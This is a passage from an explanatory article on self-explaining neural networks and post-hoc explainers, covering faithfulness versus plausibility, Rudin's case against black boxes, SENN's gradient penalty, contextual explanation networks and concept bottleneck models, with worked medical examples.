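# Self-explaining neural networks and post-hoc explanation of black-box models

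## Two ways to explain a neural network's prediction

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, that turns an input such as an image into an output such as a diagnosis. Modern networks have so many weights, in so many layers, that nobody can follow the path from input to output by inspection, so people call them black-box models. Researchers have tried to explain their predictions in two ways. Some build a self-explaining network, which they train to produce a prediction and an explanation together. Others apply a post-hoc explainer, a separate procedure that explains a trained model without changing it. Medicine is one of the main fields for both approaches, because a doctor who receives a diagnosis from a machine has to decide whether to act on it.

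A network that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, for example, takes a grid of pixel brightnesses as input. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds them up and passes the totals through a simple non-linear function. The last layer converts a single total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability of pneumonia. To set the weights, engineers feed in thousands of X-rays that doctors have labelled. For each image, they compute a loss, a number that grows as the network's probability moves away from the label, and adjust every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss.

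After enough rounds of this, the network might output only the number 0.9 for a new patient. A radiologist who disagrees cannot tell whether the 0.9 came from a white patch in the lung or from the hospital's marker in the corner of the film. The marker can predict pneumonia well if one hospital sent in more of the sick patients. A feature that predicts the label in the training data for a reason unrelated to the disease is called a shortcut.

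### The two pipelines

Post-hoc explanation begins after that training ends and leaves the weights fixed. The explainer tests how the finished model responds to the patient's X-ray. Some explainers cover up parts of the image and record how far the probability falls; LIME and SHAP, the two best known, mostly work this way. Others use the weights to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel. The result is usually an attribution, a score for how much each input feature contributed to this one prediction. A saliency map shows these scores as a heatmap over the image.

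Such an explainer has no influence on the predictions, as Camburu (2020) points out in the thesis *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, so the 0.9 stays 0.9 whatever the heatmap looks like. A hospital that already owns a good model can therefore add explanations without changing it, but whether they reflect how the model works depends entirely on the quality of the probing. Some explainers fit a simpler model that imitates the original, and Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* that the two models may use completely different mechanisms.

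A self-explaining network requires a change to the training itself. Camburu describes two connected modules, a predictor and an explanation generator, which developers generally train jointly. In the simplest case the loss then has two terms:

L = L(prediction) + λ · L(explanation)

Here λ sets the weight of the explanation term. That term may compare the network's explanations with ones that radiologists wrote or, where none exist, may only reward a property such as brevity. Because training uses both terms together, the generator affects what the predictor learns and can raise or lower its accuracy. Camburu cites a sentiment classifier whose accuracy did not fall when a generator was added and a question-answering model whose accuracy rose. After training, the network takes a new X-ray and outputs both the probability and the explanation.

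Researchers use "self-explaining" and related terms inconsistently. Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, require a self-interpretable network to produce its explanation along with its prediction and to be trainable end to end. They treat "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as synonyms. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Human-annotated rationales and explainable text classification*, reserve "ante-hoc" for an explanation that exists before the prediction and serves as its input. Lu, Yin and colleagues (2022) call their lung model self-explanatory in *Reducing Annotation Need in Self-Explanatory Models for Lung Nodule Diagnosis*, although they replaced end-to-end training with two separate stages. Danilevsky and colleagues accept any explanation that emerges from the process of prediction,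 including attention weights, the numbers many language networks use to weigh words against one another. By this broad definition, they count 36 of the 50 papers in their survey as self-explaining.

### What "self-explaining" can mean

At least three designs go by the name, and they differ in whether the prediction depends on the explanation at all.

In a bottleneck design, the network computes the prediction from the explanation. For the X-ray, it might first score a few concepts, which are features meant for people to understand, such as consolidation (fluid-filled air spaces in the lung) and effusion (fluid around the lung), and then add up the weighted scores. Suppose consolidation scores 0.8 with a weight of 3, effusion scores 0.2 with a weight of 1, and the model adds a constant of −1.5. The total is 2.4 + 0.2 − 1.5 = 1.1, a sum that a doctor can redo. The logistic function then turns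 this total into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.1) = 0.75. SENN, the architecture that Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola published in 2018, uses this design.

The doctor cannot redo the step from the pixels to the 0.8. Ji and colleagues warn that a separate structure for contributions does not guarantee meaningful ones, because intermediate values may encode spurious correlations unless the designer constrains them. Some models that work with language use a written explanation instead of concept scores. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), a study of models that handle images and text together, calls this order explain-then-predict, meaning that the label must depend only on the information in the explanation. However, simple arithmetic can no longer reproduce the label, because another network derives it from the explanation.

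A select-then-predict design consists of an extractor, which picks out part of the input, and a classifier, which receives only that part. The model is f(x) = g(e(x)), where e is the extractor and g the classifier. With the X-ray, e would keep a patch of the lower right lung and black out the rest, and g would produce the 0.9 from the patch. Camburu describes an early version for text, by Lei and colleagues in 2016, that selects a few words of a review and is penalized for long selections. Nobody has to mark the right words in advance. The explanation is certainly what the classifier received. But g is itself a black box, and Herrewijnen and colleagues observe that this kind of selection does not show how the classifier used it to reach the output.

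The side-branch design has the weakest connection between explanation and prediction. The early layers are shared, then the network splits into one branch that outputs the probability and another that outputs the explanation. *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI* (Elton, 2020) discusses two such networks for lung nodules, small growths that may or may not be cancer. Clinicians had labelled the nodules as cancerous or not and rated them from 1 to 5 on visual attributes such as sphericity, margin and spiculation (spikes at the edge). Both networks output a diagnosis and attribute scores, and their developers argued that the scores explain the diagnosis because the branches meet near the base of the network. Elton objects that they presented no evidence of any relation between the scores and the diagnosis.

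That evidence is needed because removing the attribute branch after training would not change any diagnosis. By contrast, the final step of a bottleneck network has only the concept scores as input, and that of a select-then-predict network has only the extractor's patch, so neither can make a prediction without them.

Much work on language and images uses a variant in which the explanation branch takes the predicted label as input and generates a justification for it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, lists this predict-then-explain ordering alongside explain-then-predict and joint generation. Apart from any shared training, predict-then-explain differs little from a post-hoc explainer.

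### Faithfulness and plausibility

The standard terms for judging explanations owe much to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece on language models by Jacovi and Goldberg (2020). Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing it is to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg complain that researchers often measure plausibility and report it as faithfulness.

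Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful to the model. A model classifies texts and displays a heatmap over the words. The heatmap highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the content words convincing and the punctuation odd, so they accept the right answers more often and do better than they would without the heatmaps. Yet the highlighting has no connection with how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg concede that the case is extreme, since a designer would have to know in advance when the model errs. The point also applies to milder cases, because any correlation between convincing explanations and correct answers will help users somewhat, whether or not the explanations are faithful.

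An explanation of the X-ray prediction would be plausible but unfaithful if the network output 0.9 because of the hospital's marker while the explanation highlighted a hazy area in the lower right lung. The radiologist would see the haze too, find the explanation reasonable and trust the number. A heatmap centred on the marker would be far more useful, even though it would seem less plausible.

### Why joint training is not enough

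The two-term loss allows this because neither term compares the explanation with the network's computation. The prediction term compares the probability with the label, and the explanation term compares the explanation with what a radiologist wrote. A side-branch network can therefore do well on both terms while using the marker to compute the probability and the haze to generate the sentence. Sharing the early layers may encourage the branches to use the same features, but it does not force them to.

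Training on human-written explanations teaches a network to be plausible, and better explanations from radiologists would not make it faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can supply the training examples that faithfulness would require, because anyone who could state the model's true reasons would already understand it and need no explanation. As a check, Elton proposes measuring the mutual information (a measure of statistical dependence that also captures non-linear relations) between the branches' outputs and the activations in the layer where the branches split. A high value would show that both branches draw on the same information, but not that the diagnosis uses the attributes.

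A select-then-predict network can give misleading explanations even though it computes its prediction from the explanation, as Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026) proved in *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*. They studied networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes with links between them, such as the atoms of a molecule. In their example, each graph has red and blue nodes, and the correct label is positive when blue outnumbers red. Every graph also contains one green and one violet node, which are irrelevant to the label. The extractor can count the red and blue nodes, then select the violet node if there are more blue nodes and the green node otherwise. The classifier only has to map violet to positive and green to negative. The network then classifies every graph correctly, but its explanation for each prediction is a node that has no bearing on the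 correct label.

In this failure, called encoding, the prediction is hidden in the choice of what to show. For example, a network that reads X-rays could show the top left corner of the film for pneumonia and the bottom right corner for a healthy lung. Azzolin and colleagues show that, for five published architectures, such a solution reaches the lowest possible expected loss whenever every input contains these irrelevant parts, one for each class, so minimizing the loss does not rule it out. When they trained three architectures on four datasets to give irrelevant explanations, accuracy never fell by more than two points. They also trained networks whose explanations closely matched the ones people had marked as correct, although the predictions also relied on other attributes.

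Those networks were built to mislead, but Azzolin and colleagues found that degenerate explanations can also arise unintentionally. *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?* (2023), an earlier test of the same family of networks, had already found that their explanations were not guaranteed to be faithful and that faithfulness varied widely between datasets.

### Stability, and testing for faithfulness

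Nobody can look up a black-box model's true reasons and compare, so tests of faithfulness have to be indirect. One of them rests on an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind much of the literature: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Stability is the property at issue, namely how little an explanation changes when the input changes slightly. For an X-ray x, a slightly altered copy x′ and an explanation E, one can measure it as

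‖E(x) − E(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

where a small ratio means a stable explanation. If faint noise leaves the probability at 0.9 but moves the heatmap from the lung to the shoulder, something is wrong.

The stability test is better at catching bad explanations than at confirming good ones. A procedure that outlines the heart on every X-ray is perfectly stable but doesn't explain the network's predictions. The assumption that similar images should have similar explanations is also open to doubt, since a network may reach the same output in different ways on two similar images.

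Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given task or region of inputs, because they do not expect any explanation to be strictly faithful. An explanation simplifies, so it must lose something, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) offers a practical measure in this spirit. An observer tries to predict the model's output on a related input, both with and without the explanation of the original answer. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions. Because the observer is predicting the model's output rather than the correct answer, random words that merely look sensible would not help.

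How much this proves depends on how varied the related inputs are. Elton gives an example from work on CT scans. A radiologist finds the first lumbar vertebra by looking for the lowest vertebra with ribs attached and taking the next one down. Elton's networks for the same job were brittle, which suggests that they used some other cue, perhaps a bright object just above the kidneys. The radiologist's rule would predict such a network's output quite well on ordinary patients, but it would still be the wrong account of the mechanism. The error would show only in patients with unusual anatomy, where a hospital most needs to know about it.

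### Three positions and four disputes

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin is the best-known advocate of building the explanation into the model, arguing that built-in explanations are more faithful than anything added later. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that inherent interpretability is only a claim until someone has tested it, and that built-in explanations should face the same tests as post-hoc ones. Others prefer to train the most accurate model available and explain it afterwards. A third group thinks both camps give explanation too much weight, and that clinical testing of how well a model works on patients should decide whether a hospital uses it.

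Researchers disagree about whether either kind of explanation accurately describes what the model computed. They also disagree about what is at fault when an explanation looks wrong. The model may have reasoned badly, or the explainer may have misrepresented its reasoning, and the difficulty of telling which is called the ownership problem. Building the explanation into the model does not obviously solve this problem. Camburu found that a self-explaining model could produce contradictory explanations, such as "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no ...", and concluded that the fault might lie in either the decision process or the explanation.

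Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. Elton grants that nobody has established it rigorously but sees much evidence for it, since the best computer vision systems are not interpretable in Rudin's sense. The remaining dispute is whether explanations help clinicians make better decisions. That has to be studied separately, because in Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical example, users shown heatmaps as explanations did better with random ones.

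## The case for building the explanation into the model

### Rudin's argument

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for built-in explanation. If a separate explanation were completely faithful to what a black-box model computes, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the model any more. So if people still need the black box, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. Rudin concludes that such explanations "must be wrong", and that high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, call for models that people can follow directly.

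Rudin imagines an explanation that agrees with the original model 90% of the time. A tenth of the explanations are then wrong. This would matter less if users knew which ones, but a doctor looking at a single patient cannot tell whether that patient's explanation is wrong, and so has reason to doubt the prediction too.

Even an imitation that agreed perfectly with the original model would not explain it if the two relied on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that the fitted model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. But age and criminal history both correlate with race, and COMPAS appears to be non-linear, so a linear imitation may give race a weight it does not have in the original.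 Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race directly. She would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" and keep the word "explanation" for accounts of what the model does.

Other explanations give too little information to be useful. Rudin shows two heatmaps for one photograph of a dog, one marking the evidence for a Siberian husky and the other the evidence for a transverse flute. They look essentially the same. A heatmap of this kind shows which pixels mattered but not how the network used them.

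The argument's weak step is to infer that an explanation is wrong because it is not identical to the model it explains. The statement that blacking out the hospital's marker leaves a certain prediction unchanged is incomplete, since it does not describe the whole network, but it may still be true. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, makes the related objection that strict fidelity is an odd thing to demand of explanations, since the natural sciences are full of idealisations, deliberate distortions that nobody counts as failures. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that interpretable models are themselves simplifications of the world.

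That comparison overlooks a difference that matters to Rudin, whose concern is how the model works. A short scoring rule may be wrong about the disease, but the doctor can see exactly what it calculates. With a post-hoc explanation, the doctor has to worry both that the explanation may misrepresent the model and that the model may be wrong about the patient. Rudin also complains that engineers then have two models to debug when something goes wrong.

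Her other practical argument concerns information the model never receives. The COMPAS score does not include the seriousness of the current charge, so judges have to combine the score and the seriousness somehow. Many may not know that the score leaves this out. If the formula were public, they could see the omission at once and would have some basis for deciding how far to adjust the score.

Rudin's medical example is less clear-cut. Zech and colleagues noticed that their pneumonia network was picking up the word "portable" on X-rays, which describes the equipment, not the lungs. Rudin writes that an interpretable model would have exposed the problem, but adds "or even an explainable model", by which she means a black box with a post-hoc explanation. So she accepts that an imperfect explanation can catch at least some shortcuts.

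### Is there an accurate model that people can read?

The argument matters little in practice if readable models predict much worse. Rudin's evidence that they don't have to comes mostly from tables of meaningful variables. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1%. Being able to interpret the results, and then correct and reprocess the data, improved performance much more. In Broward County, Florida, a machine-learned list of three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted arrests with error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. However, COMPAS is a weak test of whether readable models can match unreadable ones. Rudin says it is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and the formula might be quite readable if published.

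She also offers a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. The Rashomon set for a dataset contains every model whose accuracy comes within some margin of the best. The set may be large because finite data often cannot separate the candidates, and a large and varied set probably includes a simple model. Very different algorithms often score about the same on one dataset, which is consistent with this argument. The argument is still a conjecture about what is likely, and even if a simple model exists, it may be impossible to find in a reasonable time.

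Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. A milder rule would only require organisations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. Both would take extra work, because constraints such as brevity make the optimisation harder and someone with knowledge of the field has to decide what "interpretable" means there. *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021) points out that nobody can retrofit an interpretable design to a system already in service.

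### From linear regression to SENN

Short rule lists do not work for images, and Rudin accepts that sparsity makes no sense at the level of pixels. SENN is an attempt to keep the readable arithmetic of a simple model while neural networks supply the numbers that go into it. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, begin with linear regression:

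f(x) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θₙxₙ + θ₀

"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" gives three reasons why people can interpret a linear model. The inputs are measured quantities, each coefficient θᵢ shows the direction and size of one input's effect, and the contributions are added together, so each input's effect can be read separately. However, the coefficients are the same for every case, which makes the model too rigid for most hard problems.

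Their first change is to let the coefficients depend on the input. Leaving out the constant, the model becomes

f(x) = θ(x)ᵀx

where a neural network computes θ(x) afresh for each x. Statisticians have long used varying-coefficient models, in which some variables modify the coefficients of others, and Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, place SENN in that line. In SENN the inputs modify their own coefficients.

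Letting the weights θ depend on the input x makes the linear model θ(x)ᵀx much more expressive, but without further constraints on θ, the model loses all its interpretability. For any function F, however complicated, setting θ(x) = F(x)·x/‖x‖² gives θ(x)ᵀx = F(x) for every non-zero x. Any black box can therefore be written as a weighted sum, so this form alone does not ensure that the weights are meaningful.

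The next change replaces raw inputs with concepts. A single pixel means little to a radiologist, who thinks in terms of texture and shape. A function h(x), the concept encoder, turns the image into k scores, each for the degree to which one concept is present:

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

An expert can define the concepts in advance, or a network can learn them. Finally, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola replace the sum with a more general aggregator g, which gives f(x) = g(θ₁(x)h₁(x), …, θₖ(x)hₖ(x)). They call such a model self-explaining if it meets five conditions:

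1. The aggregator g is monotone and additively separable, so each concept's contribution enters on its own and none multiplies another.
2. Increasing any product θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x) never lowers the output.
3. The coefficients are stable relative to the concepts. Around every input x₀ there is some distance δ and some constant L such that, for any x closer to x₀ than δ, ‖θ(x) − θ(x₀)‖ ≤ L‖h(x) − h(x₀)‖.
4. Each hᵢ(x) is an interpretable representation of x.
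5. The number of concepts, k, is small.

The explanation of a prediction is then the list of pairs (hᵢ(x), θᵢ(x)). An ordinary sum satisfies the conditions on the aggregator. The designer has to ensure that the concepts are interpretable and few enough, and Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that how to do this depends on the application. Training has to handle the remaining condition, that the coefficients are stable.

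### The gradient penalty and the full loss

In a linear model, a coefficient is also a slope, so if θ₁ is 2, raising the first input by one unit raises the output by 2. When coefficients vary with the input, they can differ from the slopes. Suppose a network has one input, uses it directly as the concept, and has learned θ(x) = x, so f(x) = x². At x = 3 the displayed coefficient is 3 but the slope is 6, so a user who relied on the coefficient would expect half the change that actually occurs.

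Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want θ(x) to behave like the derivative of f with respect to the concepts. They found this hard to enforce directly, so they used the chain rule to obtain a condition on quantities that software can calculate:

L_θ = ‖∇ₓf(x) − θ(x)ᵀJₕ(x)‖

Here ∇ₓf(x) lists the slopes of the output with respect to each input, and the Jacobian Jₕ(x) is a table of the slopes of each concept score with respect to each input. *Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited*, a blog post about an extension of SENN, describes the formula as comparing the derivative of the whole network with the derivative the network would have if the coefficients stayed fixed.

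For a simple sum, the product rule shows what is left after the subtraction:

L_θ = ‖h₁(x)∇θ₁(x) + … + hₖ(x)∇θₖ(x)‖

This is the part of the output's slope that comes from changes in the coefficients. In the x² example, the slope is 6 and the coefficient is 3, so this part is 6 − 3 = 3. It would be zero if the coefficient stayed at 3 near that point. Training therefore pushes the network towards coefficients that vary slowly, so that it acts like a linear model close to any one input but remains non-linear overall.

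If nobody has defined the concepts, SENN has to learn them too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola ask for concepts that preserve the relevant information about the input, overlap little, and mean something to people. To preserve information they train h as an autoencoder: a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the image x from the concept scores alone, and the loss grows with the difference between x and the reconstruction x̂. The full loss is

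L = L_y(f(x), y) + λL_θ(f) + ξL_h(x, x̂)

The first term is the usual prediction loss, λ weights the gradient penalty, and ξ weights the reconstruction error. All parts of the model are trained together. To limit overlap between concepts, training also encourages sparsity, which means only a few should be active for any one image.

No term in this loss measures whether people can interpret a concept. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola instead display the training images on which each concept scores highest, and people must work out what the images have in common. In their model of handwritten digits, one concept seems to correspond to diagonal strokes, which occur mostly in 7s.

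### A worked example

Suppose a SENN estimates whether a lung nodule is cancerous from three concepts: irregular margin, calcification and large size. For one patient the concept scores are h = (0.9, 0.2, 0.6) and the coefficients are θ = (2.0, −1.5, 0.5). The negative coefficient means that calcification counts against cancer for this patient.

| Concept | Score h | Coefficient θ | Contribution θ·h | Probability without it |
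|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular margin | 0.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.50 |
| Calcification | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 | 0.89 |
| Large size | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.82 |

The contributions add up to 1.8, and the logistic function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−1.8) = 0.86. Setting a concept's coefficient to zero removes it from the prediction. Without the irregular margin, the total is −0.3 + 0.3 = 0 and the probability falls to 0.50, so this prediction depends almost entirely on the margin. A radiologist who thinks the margin is smooth can see which number to dispute.

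A reader can also use the coefficients to predict the effect of small changes. If the gradient penalty has worked, a slightly different scan with a margin score of 1.0 and the other scores unchanged should have a total of about 2.0.

### What the 2018 experiments found

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested SENN on MNIST (a standard collection of handwritten digits), several small tabular datasets from a public repository, and the COMPAS data. For the tabular datasets, they used the raw variables as concepts.

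"Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks" tests faithfulness by removing features one at a time, recording how far the predicted probability falls, and correlating these drops with the relevance scores. It reports that SENN does better on this test than LIME and SHAP. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because removing a feature in SENN means setting its coefficient to zero while the others stay the same, which subtracts exactly that feature's term, θᵢhᵢ, from the sum. The drops are therefore almost bound to be related to the relevance scores. Changing a real scan would also make the network compute new coefficients, which the test leaves out.

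In the more demanding stability test, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched around each input for the highest ratio of explanation change to input change. For SENN, they used concept scores in place of the input. They reported that SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than every other method. On their conference poster, the ratios for a single handwritten 7 are 6.23 for LIME, between 0.91 and 1.66 for five other post-hoc methods, and 0.01 for SENN. When they added faint noise to a digit, a conventional network's probability changed by no more than 0.0001, but the post-hoc explanations changed visibly.

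The size of the gap should be interpreted with some caution because the ratios have different units. SENN's ratio compares a few coefficients with a few concept scores, while the others compare heatmaps with pixels. SENN was also trained with a penalty designed to make its coefficients stable. However, the search for bad cases could use SENN's gradients but had to treat the post-hoc methods as black boxes. It made only 40 queries for LIME, and a more thorough search could only have made LIME look worse.

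On MNIST, the model reached 99.11% accuracy with no gradient penalty and 98.7% at the strongest penalty tested, λ = 1. On COMPAS, it reached 82.02%, against 78.54% for logistic regression. There was generally a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although the penalty often improved accuracy, probably because it reduced overfitting.

The most persuasive result may be SENN's explanation of a mistake it made on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. It labelled a deer as a ship, and the explanation suggested that the blue background had counted against "deer". Built-in explanations are supposed to make this sort of diagnosis possible, but this is a single picture that the researchers chose to show.

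Later work was less favourable. A replication, *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, came close to the original accuracy, with 98.9% on MNIST and 80.9% on COMPAS. But it also found that the model "rarely generates good explanations" and that enforcing stability reduced accuracy more than the original paper had reported. On harder images, *A Framework for Learning Ante-hoc Explainable Models via Concepts* (2021) compared SENN with a newer concept model built on the same type of image network. SENN scored 84.50% on CIFAR-10 and 58.55% on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the newer model scored 91.68% and 65.09%. Both models learned their concepts without labels, so the gap probably reflects SENN's design more than its use of concepts.

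### The network behind the coefficients

A reviewer for the NIPS conference raised the main objection to SENN before *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) was published. The reviewer wrote that the design "just moves the uninterpretability", because a neural network computes θ(x) and neural networks are notoriously hard to interpret. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say they rely on θ for most of the model's capacity, and in their image models they gave it a network at least as large as the concept encoder's.

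Suppose a second patient's nodule has the same concept scores, (0.9, 0.2, 0.6), but the network produces coefficients of (0.5, −1.5, 2.0). The total is 0.45 − 0.3 + 1.2 = 1.35, and the probability is 0.79. Size matters most for this patient, whereas the margin mattered most for the first, and the explanation doesn't show why. The stability condition allows this because it only applies to inputs within some distance δ of each other, and the two scans may be far apart.

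The penalty can make the coefficients a fair description of how the output would respond if this scan changed very slightly. This is useful, since without the penalty the coefficients need not describe even that. But the reviewer objected that people usually want to know why this input led to this output when others did not, which requires comparisons across the whole range of inputs.

*Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability (HILL 2019 Version)* (2019) raises a related problem with the penalty, which treats a good explanation as a first-order Taylor approximation, the straight line that touches a curve at one point. This line often differs from the one that best fits the model over a whole neighbourhood. If a radiologist wants to know how the prediction would change if the margin were clearly smoother, the slope at the original scan may be a poor guide.

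The penalty does not fully guarantee stability either. It measures the combined effect of changes in the coefficients, and these changes can cancel out. If the first patient's scan changed in a way that left the concept scores alone but moved the coefficients from (2.0, −1.5, 0.5) to (2.2, −1.5, 0.2), the total would be 1.98 − 0.3 + 0.12, which is still 1.8. If the total stayed at 1.8 throughout the change, the penalty in that direction would be zero, even though the explanation had changed. Training also applies the penalty only at the training images, so the coefficients can still shift abruptly between them.

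SENN is only partly interpretable by Rudin's standard. The final sum is exact, and no second model is needed to imitate it. But a completely faithful account of the prediction would have to include the networks that produced θ(x) and h(x), which people can't interpret.

*Self-Explaining Neural Networks Revisited* points out that an autoencoder used as the concept encoder may keep information that is irrelevant to the prediction, such as the slant of someone's handwriting, and may mix several properties in one score. *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models* traces successful attacks on the explanations to the concept encoder, which the gradient penalty does not protect.

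Some later work applies SENN where the inputs already have names, which avoids the problem of learned concepts. *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-explaining Neural Networks* (2021) extends it to time series, to infer which variables help to predict others. *CoxSE* (2026) adapts it to survival analysis, which models the time until an event such as death. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) keeps the original three-part loss. In all three, a neural network still computes the coefficients.

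*Q-SENN* (Norrenbrock, Rudolph and Rosenhahn, 2023) instead replaces the network θ(x) with a fixed table in which each feature counts for a class, counts against it or has no effect. Each class uses about five features from a shared pool of 50. Because the same table applies to every image, two images with identical feature scores must get the same result for the same reasons, and the gradient penalty becomes unnecessary.

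The loss of flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly. Q-SENN reached 85.9% on a dataset of 200 bird species, against 86.7% for a conventional network, and 74.3% against 76.1% on ImageNet. Norrenbrock and colleagues also tested both networks on a version of the bird dataset in which the background reveals the species during training but not in the test. Q-SENN scored 67.3% and the conventional network 39.4%, so the restricted model relied much less on the background. Q-SENN's 50 features still come from a deep network, though, and people have to work out what each one represents, with some help from a separate model that matches images to text.

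## Other self-explaining architectures

SENN computes both the concepts and their coefficients with networks that people cannot follow. Other architectures make one of these parts readable. Some drop the coefficients and either compare the image with stored cases or add up evidence from small patches. Each still contains a step that nobody can inspect, but in a different place.

### Contextual explanation networks

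A contextual explanation network (CEN) takes two inputs for each case. The context, c, is usually something complicated such as an image. The attributes, x, are named measurements such as a patient's smoking history. In the design of Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing (2017), in *Contextual Explanation Networks*, an encoder network uses only the context to produce the coefficients of a linear model, and the prediction comes from applying that model to the attributes:

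θ = φ(c), prediction = softmax(θᵀx)

Softmax turns the scores for several classes into probabilities that add up to 1. The weighted sum resembles SENN's, but its variables are measurements, so people do not have to guess what the variables mean.

An unrestricted encoder might produce a different and unstable model for every patient. Al-Shedivat and colleagues therefore have the network learn a dictionary of K simple linear models, which the encoder can only mix:

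θ = α₁(c)θ₁ + … + α_K(c)θ_K

The mixing weights α are never negative and add up to 1. Suppose a dictionary for lung cancer holds two models. One gives smoking history a coefficient of 1.5 and nodule diameter a coefficient of 0.5, while the other gives them 0.3 and 2.0. If a patient's scan leads to mixing weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the coefficients for this patient are 1.26 and 0.80. A clinician would see these coefficients, the measurements they multiply and the mixing weights. The clinician could also read the whole dictionary in advance, which SENN does not allow, but would not see why the scan led to these mixing weights.

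The training loss is the negative log-likelihood plus an optional penalty on the size of the coefficients. The negative log-likelihood is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability.

*The Intriguing Properties of Model Explanations* (Al-Shedivat, Dubey and Xing, 2018) used a CEN to classify 642 clusters of households in Uganda as poor or not poor. The context was satellite imagery and the attributes were 65 survey variables. Although the dictionary had 32 entries, the encoder usually selected one of two models, one mainly for urban areas and the other for rural ones. The two models gave quite different weights to variables such as the reliability of the water source. The CEN classified 81.5% of the clusters correctly, compared with 75.7% for logistic regression on the survey variables alone.

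The design fails if the context alone predicts the label. The encoder can then produce one linear model for every cancerous scan and another for every healthy scan, a form of encoding in which the measurements no longer affect the answer. To prevent this, Al-Shedivat and colleagues add a loss term that rewards uncertainty about the label when only the coefficients are known. Training estimates this uncertainty by applying each patient's coefficients to other patients' measurements. The loss increases if the answer hardly changes, because the coefficients have then determined it on their own.

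They also prove a lower bound on how much the explanations contribute to accuracy:

contribution ≥ (δ − 1)/log|Y| − ε

Here ε is the largest expected error, |Y| is the number of classes, and δ is the least uncertainty, in bits, that remains about the label once the coefficients are known. The bound can be useful when there are many classes. It guarantees nothing for a yes-or-no diagnosis, because uncertainty about a binary label never exceeds one bit, so the right-hand side is never positive.

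Poor attributes at least lower a CEN's accuracy. When Al-Shedivat and colleagues added noise to the attributes, the CEN made more errors. They also used LIME to explain a conventional network that did not use the attributes, and LIME could still fit that network's predictions almost perfectly when the attributes were very noisy.

### Concept bottleneck models

A CEN needs somebody to supply the attributes for every new patient. A concept bottleneck model estimates them from the image. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, use a network g to predict concepts that experts have chosen and a second network f to predict the diagnosis from those concepts alone, so the output is f(g(x)). Training requires images for which experts have labelled both the diagnosis y and each concept cⱼ. The loss for training both networks together is

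L = L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

The first term penalises wrong diagnoses and the second penalises wrong concept scores. Engineers can also train g first and then train f on g's predictions, or train f separately on the experts' concept labels.

Koh and colleagues tested the design on 36,369 knee X-rays, grading arthritis from 0 to 3 using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The jointly trained model had a root mean square error of 0.418, slightly better than the 0.441 of a conventional network. A bottleneck trained in sequence needed only about a quarter of the data to match the conventional network. On photographs of 200 bird species, the joint model did somewhat worse, with an error rate of 19.9% compared with the conventional network's 17.5%.

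*Concept Bottleneck Models* also tests whether the ten knee concepts can be recovered from the internal activations of a conventional network and of a SENN. The error was about 0.68 for both, compared with about 0.53 for the bottleneck models. SENN's learned features were therefore no closer to the radiologists' concepts than a conventional network's, which is a good reason to collect concept labels when a field already has standard concepts.

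### Correcting a concept by hand

A clinician using a bottleneck model sees a named score for each concept next to the diagnosis and can overwrite a score that looks wrong. In the knee model, the clinician's value directly replaces the predicted one. The software then runs f again with the new value.

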